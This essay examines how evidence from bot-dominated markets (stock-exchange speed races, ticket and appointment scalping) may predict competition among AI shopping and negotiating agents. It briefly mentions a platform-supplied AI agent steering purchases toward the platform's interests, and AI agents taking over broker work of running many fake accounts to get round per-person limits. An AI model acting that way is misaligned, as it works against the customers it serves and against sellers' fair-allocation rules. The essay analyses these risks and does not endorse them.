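# What Bot-Dominated Markets Predict About Economies of Competing AI Agents

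## Bots, AI agents and the rules that decide who gets what

In a bot-dominated market, programs win most of what participants compete for. These programs, called bots, buy, sell or bid by fixed or learned rules, without a person approving each step. Stock exchanges are the best-documented case, but bots also compete for tickets, limited sneaker releases, online auction lots and trades on blockchains. Companies such as Meta and OpenAI now also offer AI agents, which are systems built on large language models that search, negotiate or pay on behalf of a person or company. If these agents come to do a large part of the world's buying and selling, they will compete with one another for the same apartments, concert seats and jobs. The older bot markets provide the longest record of what happens when software competes in this way.

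How far the record carries over depends on whether AI agents behave as bots do, and on whether they compete under the same rules.

### Bots and AI agents

A checkout bot has one narrow task, which is to monitor a product page, put the item in the cart the moment the sale opens and fill in the payment form. A trading bot does something similarly narrow on an exchange, such as buying one stock whenever the price of a related one rises. The best-known kind of bot trading, high-frequency trading, has no precise legal definition, but the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) describes it as placing orders in small fractions of a second. Aldridge's survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that by the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making (standing ready to buy and sell at posted prices) on most exchanges.

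A market is bot-dominated if bots win its contests, regardless of how many of the participants are bots. In a limited sneaker release, most of those trying to buy may be people, but bots still dominate if they end up with the pairs. Bots that visit a grocery site all day to copy its prices don't dominate it, because they don't keep shoppers from buying anything.

An AI agent takes instructions in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, defines AI agents as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments to achieve goals for a human principal, the person or firm that deploys it. Someone can ask for quiet headphones under $200 and leave the agent to decide what "quiet" means, which shops to visit and whether to haggle. Because of that flexibility, the agent may misread the customer's instructions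 or meet a case they don't cover, problems that checkout bots hardly have.

To a shop, checkout bots and AI shopping agents can look much alike. Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, sorts agents by how they pay. Some use a commerce protocol, a channel through which the store gives the agent direct access to its checkout. Others, including Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok, use the store's own pages as a shopper would. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that this second group placed 80% of agent orders on Forter's network in the week of November 23, 2026, up from 15% in the week of September 7. Most agent orders that Forter sees therefore now go through the same pages as orders from checkout bots and are subject to the same rules.

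Checkout bots can buy without a person's approval, which gives them an advantage in a race against some AI agents. When Stripe, a payment company, first opened its Link wallet to agents, a person had to review each purchase before the agent received a card number, according to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. The company planned to add spending limits and to let customers choose when an agent may act alone. Until a customer allows that, the agent has to wait for approval on a phone.

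Agents still buy very little. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) compares the $20 million in AI agent orders that Stripe recorded over the 2026 Black Friday to Cyber Monday weekend, a New York Times figure, with the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period of 2025. That is about one dollar in two thousand. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) also puts agents' share of the weekend's transactions below 1%. Agent orders are growing very fast from this tiny base. Forter counted 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season, averaging $218 against $98 for direct purchases. But customers are wary. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction, and that a Visa test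 found agents still get many simple errands wrong. Some retailers, including Amazon, block agents outright (Marketplace, *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers*, 2026). These figures cover only retail purchases, made with what Stripe's head of economic research called "a three-month-old technology".

### How a market's rules create a prize

An exchange keeps an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet taken. Suppose the book for one stock shows a buyer at $10.00 and a seller at $10.02. The two-cent gap, called the spread, is a cost to ordinary traders because someone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses two cents.

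If two sellers both ask $10.02, the one whose order arrived earlier sells first. Exchanges apply this rule, called time priority, to orders at the same price. Because the exchange handles orders one at a time, "someone is always first", as Budish (2016) puts it, even if only by a nanosecond. Shops follow the same rule without an order book when they give the last pair of shoes to the first customer who completes checkout.

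Latency is the delay between an event and the moment a trader's reaction reaches the market. Under time priority, a firm that reacts in 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) beats one that takes 60, and the size of the lead doesn't matter.

If news then makes the share worth $10.10, the offer at $10.02 becomes a stale quote. The first trader to reach it gains eight cents a share at the seller's expense, unless the seller cancels the offer first. Those eight cents are a prize, meaning the profit available to whoever wins a contest that the market's rules create. A $100 ticket that resells for $250 likewise carries a prize of $150. The prize exists because the operator, whether an exchange, a shop or a ticket seller, lets whoever comes first buy something for less than it is worth.

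The prize would exist even if nobody competed for it. If it is worth $1,000 a day and ten firms each spend $100 a day on faster connections, they spend the whole amount on deciding who gets it. Economists call this waste rent dissipation. No firm can stop alone. Aldridge, following earlier work by Budish and two co-authors, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. If two firms both stay slow, both keep their profits. If only one invests in speed, it profits by trading on the other's stale quotes, which are prices the slower firm hasn't yet updated. So both invest, and competition eliminates the gain. People outside the race also pay, because a firm that expects to lose money on stale quotes will set a wider spread between its buying and selling prices.

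Automation itself can still be worthwhile. Aldridge also cites evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. The loss comes from one contest inside an automated market, so forecasters need to distinguish that contest from automation as a whole.

### Three expectations for markets of AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the stock-exchange record most directly to AI agents. They expect "high-frequency negotiation" as the counterpart of high-frequency trading. Personal assistants would bargain with one another far more often than people can, and users would keep pushing for more of it because each wants the best deal. Those with better agents would gain. The researchers cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better terms for their users, and argue that a small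 edge, repeated over a vast number of dealings, could widen the gap between rich and poor users. They also describe a more hopeful possibility, in which the extra computing goes into finding out what people want and building consensus among them.

Some experimental evidence supports the forecast that more capable agents will do better, but the forecast that agents acting more frequently will do better rests on an analogy with exchanges. Speed helps on an exchange because of time priority, which means that earlier orders at the same price are filled first. No such rule applies to two assistants haggling over a holiday rental, unless the owner simply accepts the first adequate offer.

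Tomašev and colleagues take a warning from the same source. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices collapsed suddenly, and they repeat the common explanation that automated trading triggered the collapse. Aldridge argues more narrowly that high-frequency firms amplified the fall but did not trigger it. On either account, fast programs reacting to one another made things worse, and the DeepMind researchers fear that a similar crash among AI agents could spill over into the human economy. They add that trading algorithms are "far simpler" than the agents they have in mind. This weakens the analogy, and nobody yet knows whether the difference makes the danger larger or smaller.

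Economists are more hopeful about costs. Shahidi and colleagues start from Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that transaction costs determine much of how an economy is organized. These are the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. Agents could do all of this very cheaply. People bargain impatiently because their time is short, but an agent is limited by computing power, so it can hold many negotiations at once and continue them for months. In the chapter's example, an agent opens talks in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

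The same cheapness produces congestion. When an agent can write a tailored cover letter for next to nothing, each applicant does well to send more of them, and employers drown in applications and find it harder to pick the right person. Each user's choice is sensible and the joint result may leave most of them worse off. Sellers will respond too. Many economists once expected the internet to wipe out price differences between shops, and it largely failed to, perhaps because comparing offers still took people's time. Agents remove that obstacle. But Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to answer with prices that are deliberately hard to compare, and they leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. (One of the five authors works for Amazon, which has a stake in the answer.)

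*Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that alignment, meaning that an AI system acts as its makers and users intend, is a property of the market as well as of the agent. An agent's behaviour depends on its training and also on the market's rules about which orders may interact, who has priority and when trades clear. Training agents well may not be enough, because an adaptive agent may learn whatever those rules make profitable, such as racing for speed, delaying on purpose or withdrawing its offers at a bad moment. This is a short position paper with no experiments, and it does not measure how strongly the rules affect behaviour compared with training.

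The best support for this claim comes from a 1993 study in which Gode and Sunder simulated a market with traders that bid at random but were barred from making loss-making trades. These traders captured nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as human traders did, but random traders without the ban did not. The structure of the market accounted for most of the gains. If that holds generally, evidence from bot markets should apply well to AI agents, because the rules stay the same when the traders change. Aldridge objects that random traders make independent mistakes. Agents that run on the same underlying model may all make the same mistake, and a market that handles random errors easily may not handle shared ones.

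### Five questions for a forecast

The three expectations are compatible, and each depends on particular rules. Negotiating faster helps an agent only where quicker or more persistent agents get more, and congestion arises only where attempts cost almost nothing. A forecast for a market can therefore start with five questions.

1. What is scarce, and does it sell for less than buyers would pay? The gap is the prize, and without one there is little to race for. An agent that buys a television from a well-stocked shop takes nothing from anyone else. Stripe, announcing its wallet for agents, gave a less innocent example: an agent that watches for a free table at a popular restaurant and pays the deposit. If the restaurant charges no more for a Friday evening than for a Monday, every such agent will want the same table.

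2. What decides between rivals: time, price, chance or identity? Competitors spend on whatever decides. Under time priority they buy speed. Where price decides they bid higher, and the seller receives the money, so less of it goes to waste. A lottery invites extra entries, and a limit per person invites multiple accounts, many identities under one party's control. The new technical standards for agents leave this open. Aldridge lists one for reaching tools and data, one for payment and one for identity, and against the question of who gets a resource that many agents want she writes "Not yet answered". For now the seller's existing rule applies, and in a shop that usually means first come, first served.

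3. What does one more attempt cost? Job applications are the clearest case, but websites face the same problem, since they do not charge for each page request. When an extra try is free to the sender, the volume rises until something else stops it, and whoever has to read or serve the requests bears the cost. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to put a price back on such actions, for example by charging for each post.

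4. How alike are the agents, and can one's loss trigger another's? On Forter's network three products, Muse, Grok and ChatGPT, placed 90% of agent orders in the last week of November 2026. Their users give them different instructions, so this is only a rough guide to how similarly they act. Likeness is most dangerous where losses spread. If one agent sells because a price has fallen, its sale pushes the price down further, and the next agent with the same rule sells as well.

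5. Who sets the rules, and who profits from them? On the Ethereum blockchain, firms known as block builders decide the order in which transactions take effect, and Aldridge finds that the gains from going first now flow to them. Shopping agents raise a similar problem. A customer can bring an agent of their own or use one that the platform supplies, and Shahidi and colleagues warn that the platform's agent may steer purchases toward the platform's interests. Meta gives Muse away and, Landymore reports, hopes to recover its running costs from fees on the purchases the agent makes, so the company earns more the more often Muse buys.

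## Speed races on stock exchanges: how to measure them

Researchers have measured races between bots in the most detail on stock exchanges. They also have a simple model that predicts how large the prize will be and how much firms will spend to win it. A forecaster can apply the model to other markets that use time priority, and a market operator can take the same measurements.

### One race, step by step

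Suppose the price of a futures contract on a US share index jumps in Chicago. A London share that usually moves with it is now worth more, but a market maker in London still has an offer to sell at the old price, known as a stale quote. The market maker's bot sends a message to cancel the offer, and several rival bots that saw the same jump send orders to buy. Most of these are immediate-or-cancel orders, which the exchange fills at once or cancels.

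The messages reach the exchange within millionths of a second of one another. Computers called gateways check them, a sequencer puts them in a single queue, and the matching engine, the program that keeps the order book, processes them one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, the market maker avoids the trade and every rival gets a notice that its order has expired. If a rival's order comes first, that rival buys at the old price, the market maker gets a notice that it was too late to cancel, and the remaining rivals get expiry notices.

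Firms in this race can profit from public information because the exchange always serves one firm first. Economists call this latency arbitrage. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) distinguishes it from the familiar case of a trader who profits by knowing something others don't. It can arise between any two closely linked prices, such as the price of a fund and the prices of the shares it holds, or when a single share trades in several places. When *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill) was published in 2021, US shares were trading on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on one venue could leave stale quotes on many others.

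### What determines the size of the prize

In the model of Budish and colleagues, investors arrive at random and trade for reasons of their own. Each pays the market maker half the spread, because the share's fair value lies midway between the buying and selling prices. Now and then, public news moves that value by more than half the spread. Several firms have paid to be fast. One of them posts quotes, the others wait for the quotes to go stale, and each is equally likely to win a race. Once firms have stopped joining or leaving, three amounts are equal:

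investor trades per minute × half the spread = jumps per minute × expected gain from a stale quote = number of fast firms × cost per firm

Investors pay an amount equal to the prize, and firms spend the same amount on speed. Investors' payments match the prize because a fast firm can choose between posting quotes and racing to hit another firm's. If posting quotes earned more than racing, a rival would offer a narrower spread and take the business. If it earned less, the market maker would widen the spread or stop quoting. Spending on speed matches the prize because new firms keep joining until each one's share of the prize just covers its costs.

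In an example with invented numbers, 200 investors trade one share each every minute, and news moves the share's value once a minute, by 2.01p. If half the spread is *h*, investors pay 200*h* a minute. The firm that trades against the outdated quote wins a prize of 2.01p − *h*, because it pays half the spread too. The two amounts are equal when *h* is 0.01p, which makes each of them 2.00p a minute. If speed costs each firm 0.40p a minute, the prize covers the costs of five firms.

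Every firm breaks even. Each of the four racing firms wins one race in five, which earns it 0.40p a minute on average, just enough to pay for its speed. The market maker collects 2.00p a minute from investors but loses an average of 1.60p a minute because it fails to cancel in time in four races out of five. The remaining 0.40p is exactly what its speed costs.

If the cost of speed halves to 0.20p per firm, the prize is still 2.00p, because neither the investors nor the news have changed. Ten firms now compete for it and together spend 2.00p, as before, so cheaper technology brings in more firms without reducing total spending. More news increases the prize. With two jumps a minute, half the spread rises to almost 0.02p and the prize to almost 4p, enough for about ten firms at the original cost of 0.40p each.

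Real firms have spent heavily on speed. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the example of a privately built $300 million cable from 2010. To find out whether faster technology reduces the profit available from these races, Budish and colleagues compared S&P 500 futures in Chicago with a fund in New York that tracks the same index. Over minutes the two prices move almost identically, but within a millisecond they hardly move together at all, so one is often briefly out of line with the other. The typical opportunity to profit from this lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011. Firms had to be much faster to win, but the profit on a typical opportunity barely changed. The number of opportunities rose and fell with the volatility of the market.

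This fits the model, but it covers only one pair of prices. That trade was worth an estimated $75 million or so a year, and there was no sound way to extrapolate from that figure to all the races in a market.

### Why a measurement needs the losers

The data exchanges normally sell list every order that enters the order book, every cancellation and every trade. They leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, because these never change the book. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary for general readers, compares this to seeing the winner of a race but not the losers. A purchase at a stale price looks the same in such data whether ten bots raced for it or one trader happened to want the share. Some earlier researchers instead counted price differences between exchanges. They couldn't tell which differences a trader could have exploited, so their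 totals are upper limits.

Aquilina and colleagues measured races using the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three researchers worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message about the 350 largest UK shares from August 17 to October 16, 2015. After dropping one day with damaged data, the researchers had 43 trading days and about 2.2 billion messages. These included the notices sent to traders whose orders had expired or whose cancellations came too late.

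They counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

1. At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
2. At least one of them tried to trade. The others could be trying to trade or to cancel.
3. At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
4. They all acted at the same time.

The fourth condition is hard to apply because no two messages arrive at exactly the same time, so the researchers asked whether the second bot could have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest bots needed at least another 29 to respond. A second message that arrived less than about 179 microseconds after the first therefore couldn't have been a response to its outcome, and its sender was probably reacting to the same news. The exact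 window varied with the exchange's processing time, up to a limit of 500 microseconds.

Almost none of the races found this way are coincidences. If messages had arrived at random, a typical large company's stock would have had between one and four pairs of messages close together each day, but it had hundreds of races.

### What the London messages showed

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The next 250 companies averaged 70 each, and the least active quarter of those had hardly any. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, but the winner's passed through its gateway faster. Races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day in the average FTSE 100 share, and 22% of FTSE 100 trading volume took place in races.

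The average gain per race was only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which the price can move), or around £2. In 29% of races, the winner had a loss on paper ten seconds later because the price had moved too little or in the wrong direction.

Six firms won 82% of the races and also made most of the losing attempts. Four of the six specialized in trading against other traders' quotes, and in races they took five times as much volume as they supplied. Traders outside the top six won about a fifth of the races but had posted 58% of the volume that racers took.

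In the original model, unlike in London, fast firms post all the quotes. In London, bots trying to trade won about 90% of races and bots trying to cancel won 10%. Firms outside the top six tried to cancel in less than 8% of the races that involved their quotes. The researchers' best guess is that these firms had already received notice of the sale by the time they realized a quote was stale.

Aquilina and colleagues show that the model also works with a slow market maker. In the invented example, five fast firms would all race against the market maker, each winning 0.40p a minute. The market maker would collect 2.00p a minute from investors and lose 2.00p a minute to the racers, breaking even without spending anything on speed. The spread, the prize and the total spending would not change.

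Being fast gave market makers only slight protection. In races, quotes from the top six firms lost an average of 1.70 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with 1.93 for quotes from other firms. Outside races, both groups made a small profit from quoting. This is good evidence that races are a cost of posting quotes for fast and slow firms alike.

### From half a tick to $5 billion

The study's best-known figures come from adding up these small gains. Dividing all race profits by all trading volume gives a cost of 0.42 basis points, or £41,900 for every £1 billion traded. Dividing by only the volume traded outside races gives 0.53 basis points.

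Outside races, traders paid on average about 3.2 basis points more than the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. The 0.53 basis points is 17% of that, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without races, such as batch auctions, would cut the cost of trading by 17%. This figure is calculated from the model and assumes that competition would force market makers to pass on the whole saving. Races cause the entire spread in the invented example, but real market makers also lose money to traders with private information and would keep charging for that.

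The paper also attributes about a third of the cost of trading to races. This share is larger than the 17% because it includes the full movement of the price after a race, while the 17% includes only the winner's profit, which is smaller because the winner pays half the spread.

All these results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. Aquilina and colleagues repeated the analysis with other definitions:

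| Definition of a race | Races a day, average FTSE 100 share | Share of all trading volume | Cost in basis points of all trading | Estimated cut in trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more participants within 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| 3 or more participants, main window | 229 | 12% | 0.29 | 10% |
| 2 or more participants, main window | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 2 or more participants within 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
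| 2 or more participants within 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

A narrow window misses firms racing with slightly slower equipment, while a wide one may also count bots that were only responding to the first trade. The true figure could plausibly be well above or below 17%, so a forecast should use the range of 7% to 42%.

Race profits rose and fell with trading volume, which by itself explained 81% of their daily variation. The researchers therefore estimated worldwide race profits by applying the London rate of 0.42 basis points to the value of shares traded on the world's exchanges in 2018. The result was $4.8 billion, the source of the often-quoted $5 billion a year. Other definitions of a race give estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. For the UK alone, the figure is about £60 million.

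The worldwide estimate is much less certain than the London figures. It assumes that races cost the same everywhere, although US trading is split among many more venues, which probably creates more races. It also leaves out futures, currencies and government bonds. The researchers measured what firms win in races, not what they spend on speed. In the model, these amounts are equal if any firm can join the race. But six firms win four-fifths of the races, so some of the $5 billion may be profit transferred from other traders to the winners, and only the rest is wasted spending.

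In *Sharks in the dark* (2023), Aquilina, Foley and colleagues studied dark pools, which are trading venues that hide their orders and copy their prices from an ordinary exchange. If the copied price lags behind, a fast trader can buy or sell at the old one. They report that this happens often, and that high-frequency firms almost never leave standing orders in dark pools, where they would be the victims of such trades. Randomizing the moment of execution reduced the problem. The sums may be modest, since an earlier estimate for UK dark pools was about £4.2 million a year.

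Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *The good, the bad, and latency*, studied cryptocurrency exchanges by sending millions of their own orders to Bybit and Binance. Outsiders can do this without the exchange's records, but they see only what happens to their own orders and can't count the other racers. Aldridge's survey of September 2026 still relies on the London study for the size of races on stock exchanges, though that study's data are now eleven years old.

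### Why automation can still have made trading cheaper

There is good evidence that bots improved stock markets overall. Aldridge cites Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), who linked bots to narrower spreads and more informative quotes. She also cites Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), who found that high-frequency firms tend to buy before lasting price rises, sell before lasting falls, and trade against temporary pricing errors. These trades push prices toward what shares are worth.

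Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading brought clear improvements. They add that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds.

Their finding and the favorable evidence are compatible because they involve different comparisons. The research on benefits compares markets with more automation to markets with less. The London study compares an automated market to the same market without races. Suppose human dealers charged 10 basis points and bots charge 3, of which 0.5 covers losses in races. Automation has then saved investors 7 basis points, and better rules could save them another 0.5. (The 10 is invented, while the other two are close to the London figures.)

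Investors also gain when a share's price reflects news within a second instead of a minute, but they gain almost nothing when it does so in 50 microseconds instead of 60. Those 10 microseconds can still determine which firm gets the profitable trade, so firms have a reason to keep buying speed long after it has stopped being useful to anyone else.

Some of the races the London method counts may also be less harmful than the model suggests. In about 12% of races, someone had posted a more attractive price less than 100 microseconds earlier, and several bots rushed to accept it. The trader who posted it may have wanted a quick sale, in which case there was no stale quote. But the research on benefits covers ordinary days and doesn't count the cost of a crash like the one in May 2010.

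How much latency arbitrage matters to investors depends on how much they trade. In *Flash Boys*, Michael Lewis declared the market rigged, and in 2016 the head of a lobby group for high-frequency firms called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Aquilina and colleagues find some truth in both views. Half a basis point is £5 on a £100,000 trade, too little to affect how a household saves for retirement, but a 17% saving on trading costs is a lot of money for a fund that trades billions.

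### What an operator has to log

Most regulators didn't collect exchange messages when Aquilina and colleagues wrote, and exchanges kept them inconsistently. The project took them about three years, mainly because nobody had used such data for research before. An operator that wants to detect races in its own market should keep the following:

- **Every request, including the failures.** For an exchange, that means each order and cancellation with its type, price, quantity and side, and for a cancellation the order it was meant to remove.
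- **The response to each request.** The log has to distinguish an order that the exchange filled from one that expired, and a successful cancellation from a late one.
- **The time each request arrived and the time the response left.** One clock should stamp both, ideally at the outer edge of the operator's system, where the sender's speed stops mattering. The London clock was accurate to a microsecond. The gap between arrival and response also shows how soon a rival could have learned the result.
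- **The account and the firm behind it.** A trading firm may use several accounts, so a count of accounts can make one company look like a crowd.
- **The market price before and after.** The London researchers valued each race by comparing the price the winner paid with the midpoint ten seconds later. They checked intervals from a millisecond to 100 seconds, because profits took several seconds to appear in full.

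Even a complete log misses some racers, because a bot that sees it is already too late may send nothing. Some activity may also never become an order. Celent, a consultancy, describes a complaint by the trading firm Mosaic Finance that rivals begin sending data the instant a price update arrives, and discard it if there is nothing to gain. If this one firm's allegation is right, the exchange would have to record raw network traffic as well as orders to capture this activity.

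A shop or booking site can use the same method. If it keeps only completed purchases, it can't tell whether one AI agent wanted the last table or five hundred did. It also needs to keep failed checkouts and choose a time window based on how quickly its own customers can respond. In London, a rival needed roughly 180 microseconds to learn that a quote was gone and respond. An AI agent that has to reload a page and work out its next step may need several seconds, so a window copied from a stock exchange would miss nearly all of the site's races.

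## Ticket, sneaker and appointment bots: who captures an underpriced good

When news makes a price on a stock exchange out of date, the chance to profit lasts for milliseconds. A concert promoter creates a much bigger chance by selling tickets for less than many fans would pay. Ticket brokers, who buy tickets to resell, know about it weeks in advance and have time to prepare.

*Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets* (Bhave and Budish, 2017) says economists have long wondered why sellers underprice tickets, because a low price costs the seller revenue and encourages brokers to waste money competing for the tickets. Artists often say they want ordinary fans to be able to afford a seat.

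### How competition uses up the prize

Suppose a promoter sells 1,000 tickets at $100 each and every one would resell for $180, for a total gain of $80,000. Four equally good operators compete for the tickets with bots, so each can expect to win 250 tickets and gain $20,000 before expenses. Each can therefore justify spending up to $20,000 on software, accounts and staff. If all four spend that much, their expenses equal the $80,000 gain and they make no profit.

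The fans paid $180 per ticket, and the promoter received $100. The operators spent the other $80 competing to reach the tickets first. As with fast trading firms, a fifth operator would not change total spending, because each would then spend $16,000 instead of $20,000.

As on exchanges, the contest wastes less if a few dominant operators keep part of the prize as profit. But the example leaves out the hours fans spend waiting in online queues, which the contest also wastes.

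### Getting around a limit per person

When goods are allocated solely on a first-come, first-served basis, a bot can win on speed alone. *Obstructed View*, a 2016 report by the New York Attorney General's office, found that one broker had used a bot to buy 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden in a minute. It also found that, on average, only 46% of tickets to popular concerts went on sale to the general public. The rest went to presales and industry insiders, which increased competition in the public sale.

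A bot that reaches the front of the queue can still complete a purchase much faster than a person, as Pearson's *Examples of rent seeking in economic theory* points out. But many ticket sellers now limit how many tickets each customer can buy, and some draw places in the queue at random. Under those rules, each extra account gives a broker another chance of a good place and another allowance of tickets.

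The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes how this works in unusual detail. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, filed it against Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in the Baltimore area. The FTC alleges that the company got past each of Ticketmaster's main checks:

| What Ticketmaster checked | What the company allegedly used |
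|---|---|
| The account, which had to belong to a real individual | More than 13,000 accounts, many in invented names |
| The credit card number | Thousands of card numbers, including virtual ones |
| The IP address, which identifies a computer online | Proxy services that hid the company's own addresses |
| A code sent by text message | Hundreds of SIM cards, in devices that collected the codes automatically |

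The company also bought accounts from strangers. Its flyers offered $5 to anyone who opened a Ticketmaster account and handed over the password, plus $5 to $20 each time the account received a presale code. An account with a presale code cost at most $25. The company gained an average of $534 on each Taylor Swift ticket, so an account that bought six would bring in about $3,200. A per-person limit offers little protection when a reseller can buy another person's account for so much less than it brings in.

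People do much of the work in these operations. The FTC says another broker, Elite Events, employed hundreds of buyers, many of them abroad, who used browsers that can run many separate sessions at once. A third, REPS & Co., hired workers in the Philippines and wrote an "Error Bible" to help staff get around Ticketmaster's restrictions, according to a federal complaint (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*). AI agents could plausibly take over much of this work, which would make each extra account cheaper to run.

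### How much brokers win

The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group bought 321,286 tickets to 3,261 live performances for $46.8 million between June 2022 and December 2023 and resold them for $52.4 million. On average it paid $146 a ticket and received $163. The FTC calls the $5.7 million difference "revenue", but that figure deducts only the price of the tickets. The company still had to pay for its accounts, cards and staff from that margin of about $18 a ticket.

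That is a markup of 12%, far below the 80% in the invented example. Most of these concerts evidently offered only a small profit, while a few offered a very large one. In 2023 the company bought 2,280 tickets to 38 Taylor Swift concerts, paying an average of $327 and reselling them for $861. It gained $1.2 million on those tickets, equal to more than a fifth of its gain on the 3,261 performances, from less than a hundredth as many tickets.

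Single concerts varied just as widely. These figures all come from the government's allegations:

| Broker and concert | Tickets | Accounts | Average gain per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Investment Group, Taylor Swift, March 2023 | 273 | 49 | $437 |
| Key Investment Group, Bruce Springsteen, September 2023 | 1,530 | 277 | $14 |
| REPS, Beyoncé, October 2023 | 7,624 | about 1,300 | $109 |
| REPS, Pitbull, 2024 | 5,430 | 700 | $22 |

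The Swift concert had a limit of six tickets, and the company used 49 accounts, just over the minimum it needed. Springsteen's limit was four, but the accounts averaged more than five tickets each, so the limit seems to have failed even within individual accounts.

Key Investment Group bought about 60 seats at each Swift concert, in stadiums that hold tens of thousands. A fan who missed out would almost certainly have missed out even if this broker had bought none. REPS, however, had 7,624 tickets for Beyoncé at Arrowhead Stadium in Kansas City, about a tenth of the roughly 76,000 seats the stadium has for football.

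Counts of web traffic are much weaker evidence. When Ticketmaster sold tickets for Swift's Eras Tour in November 2022, billions of requests from fans, bots and resellers overwhelmed its site, and it canceled the planned sale to the general public (Claims Journal, 2025). Ticketmaster reported 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak, on a day when it sold more than two million tickets, which is well over a thousand requests per ticket. The total mixes bots with fans reloading the page, and it comes from a company defending itself against furious customers. It is good evidence of congestion, but it doesn't show how many tickets went to bots.

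### Sneakers, restaurant tables and free appointments

Sneaker releases, like ticket sales, offer a fixed supply at less than the resale price. Good figures on sneaker releases are hard to find. In 2021, Bloomberg Businessweek profiled an Oregon reseller who had used bots to buy $132,000 worth of sneakers and made about $20,000 on them. His 15% return is close to Key Investment Group's average, though it is only one case.

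Companies that sell protection against bots publish more dramatic numbers, often reporting that bots account for most of the traffic to a popular release. These companies have a product to sell, and they usually count visits or requests. A single bot may send thousands of requests without buying any shoes.

Restaurants usually charge nothing for a reservation, so the whole resale price is profit. In 2024, the New Yorker described a college student who had made about $70,000 in a year reselling tables he booked with false phone numbers and email addresses. New York State responded that December with a law barring third-party sites from listing a restaurant's reservations without its agreement.

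Public offices that hand out appointments online have the same problem. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller, Kübler and colleagues, 2021) documents black markets for visa interviews and similar appointments in many countries. A scalper books slots under invented names and, once a customer pays, cancels the booking and immediately rebooks the slot in the customer's name. The booking then matches the customer's passport, so checking passports at the appointment doesn't detect the resale.

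A scalper of free appointments also takes less risk than a ticket broker, who has already paid for any ticket that doesn't sell. An unsold appointment costs nothing, so the scalper has little reason not to book every available slot. The office may then sit idle while people who need an appointment can't get one. In laboratory experiments, Hakimov and colleagues found that scalping was profitable under first come, first served when demand was high enough, and that it stopped when the office collected applications and assigned slots by lottery.

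### What resale is good for

Resale has a respectable economic defense. When tickets are priced low, many of the people who want them most miss out because they are at work when the sale opens or are too slow to buy. Resale lets them buy from someone who cares less about going. Brokers also take on the risk that a concert will be unpopular.

Leslie and Sorensen (2014), in *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, tried to measure both this benefit and the losses that offset it. They matched original sales of tickets to major rock concerts with later resales, then estimated a model in which fans and brokers decide how hard to compete for tickets based on expected resale prices. Resale increased the total value that ticket holders got from their seats by 5% on average, but the extra effort to get underpriced tickets and the costs of trading them offset about a third of this gain.

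In this study, resale did more good than harm. But the concerts took place in 2004, long before brokers were running thousands of accounts, and the estimate of the loss is sensitive to the details of the analysis. In an earlier draft, *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale*, Leslie and Sorensen had estimated the loss at half the gain.

Their finding is compatible with the example in which four operators waste the whole prize, because the loss of a third is a share of the benefit from moving tickets to keener fans, while the operators' $80,000 is the full gap between the two prices. Suppose resale moves the 1,000 tickets from fans who value them at $150 on average to fans who value them at $200. Resale then creates $50,000 of value, and a contest that costs $80,000 leaves everyone $30,000 worse off in total. If the original buyers valued the tickets at only $110, resale would create $90,000,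 which is more than the contest costs. Whether resale is worthwhile therefore depends on both how badly the first sale matches tickets to fans and how much the brokers spend.

The defense also uses what people will pay for a ticket to measure how much they value it. But a rich fan with a mild interest can outbid a poor fan who cares much more, and an artist who chose a low price may have wanted to prevent that.

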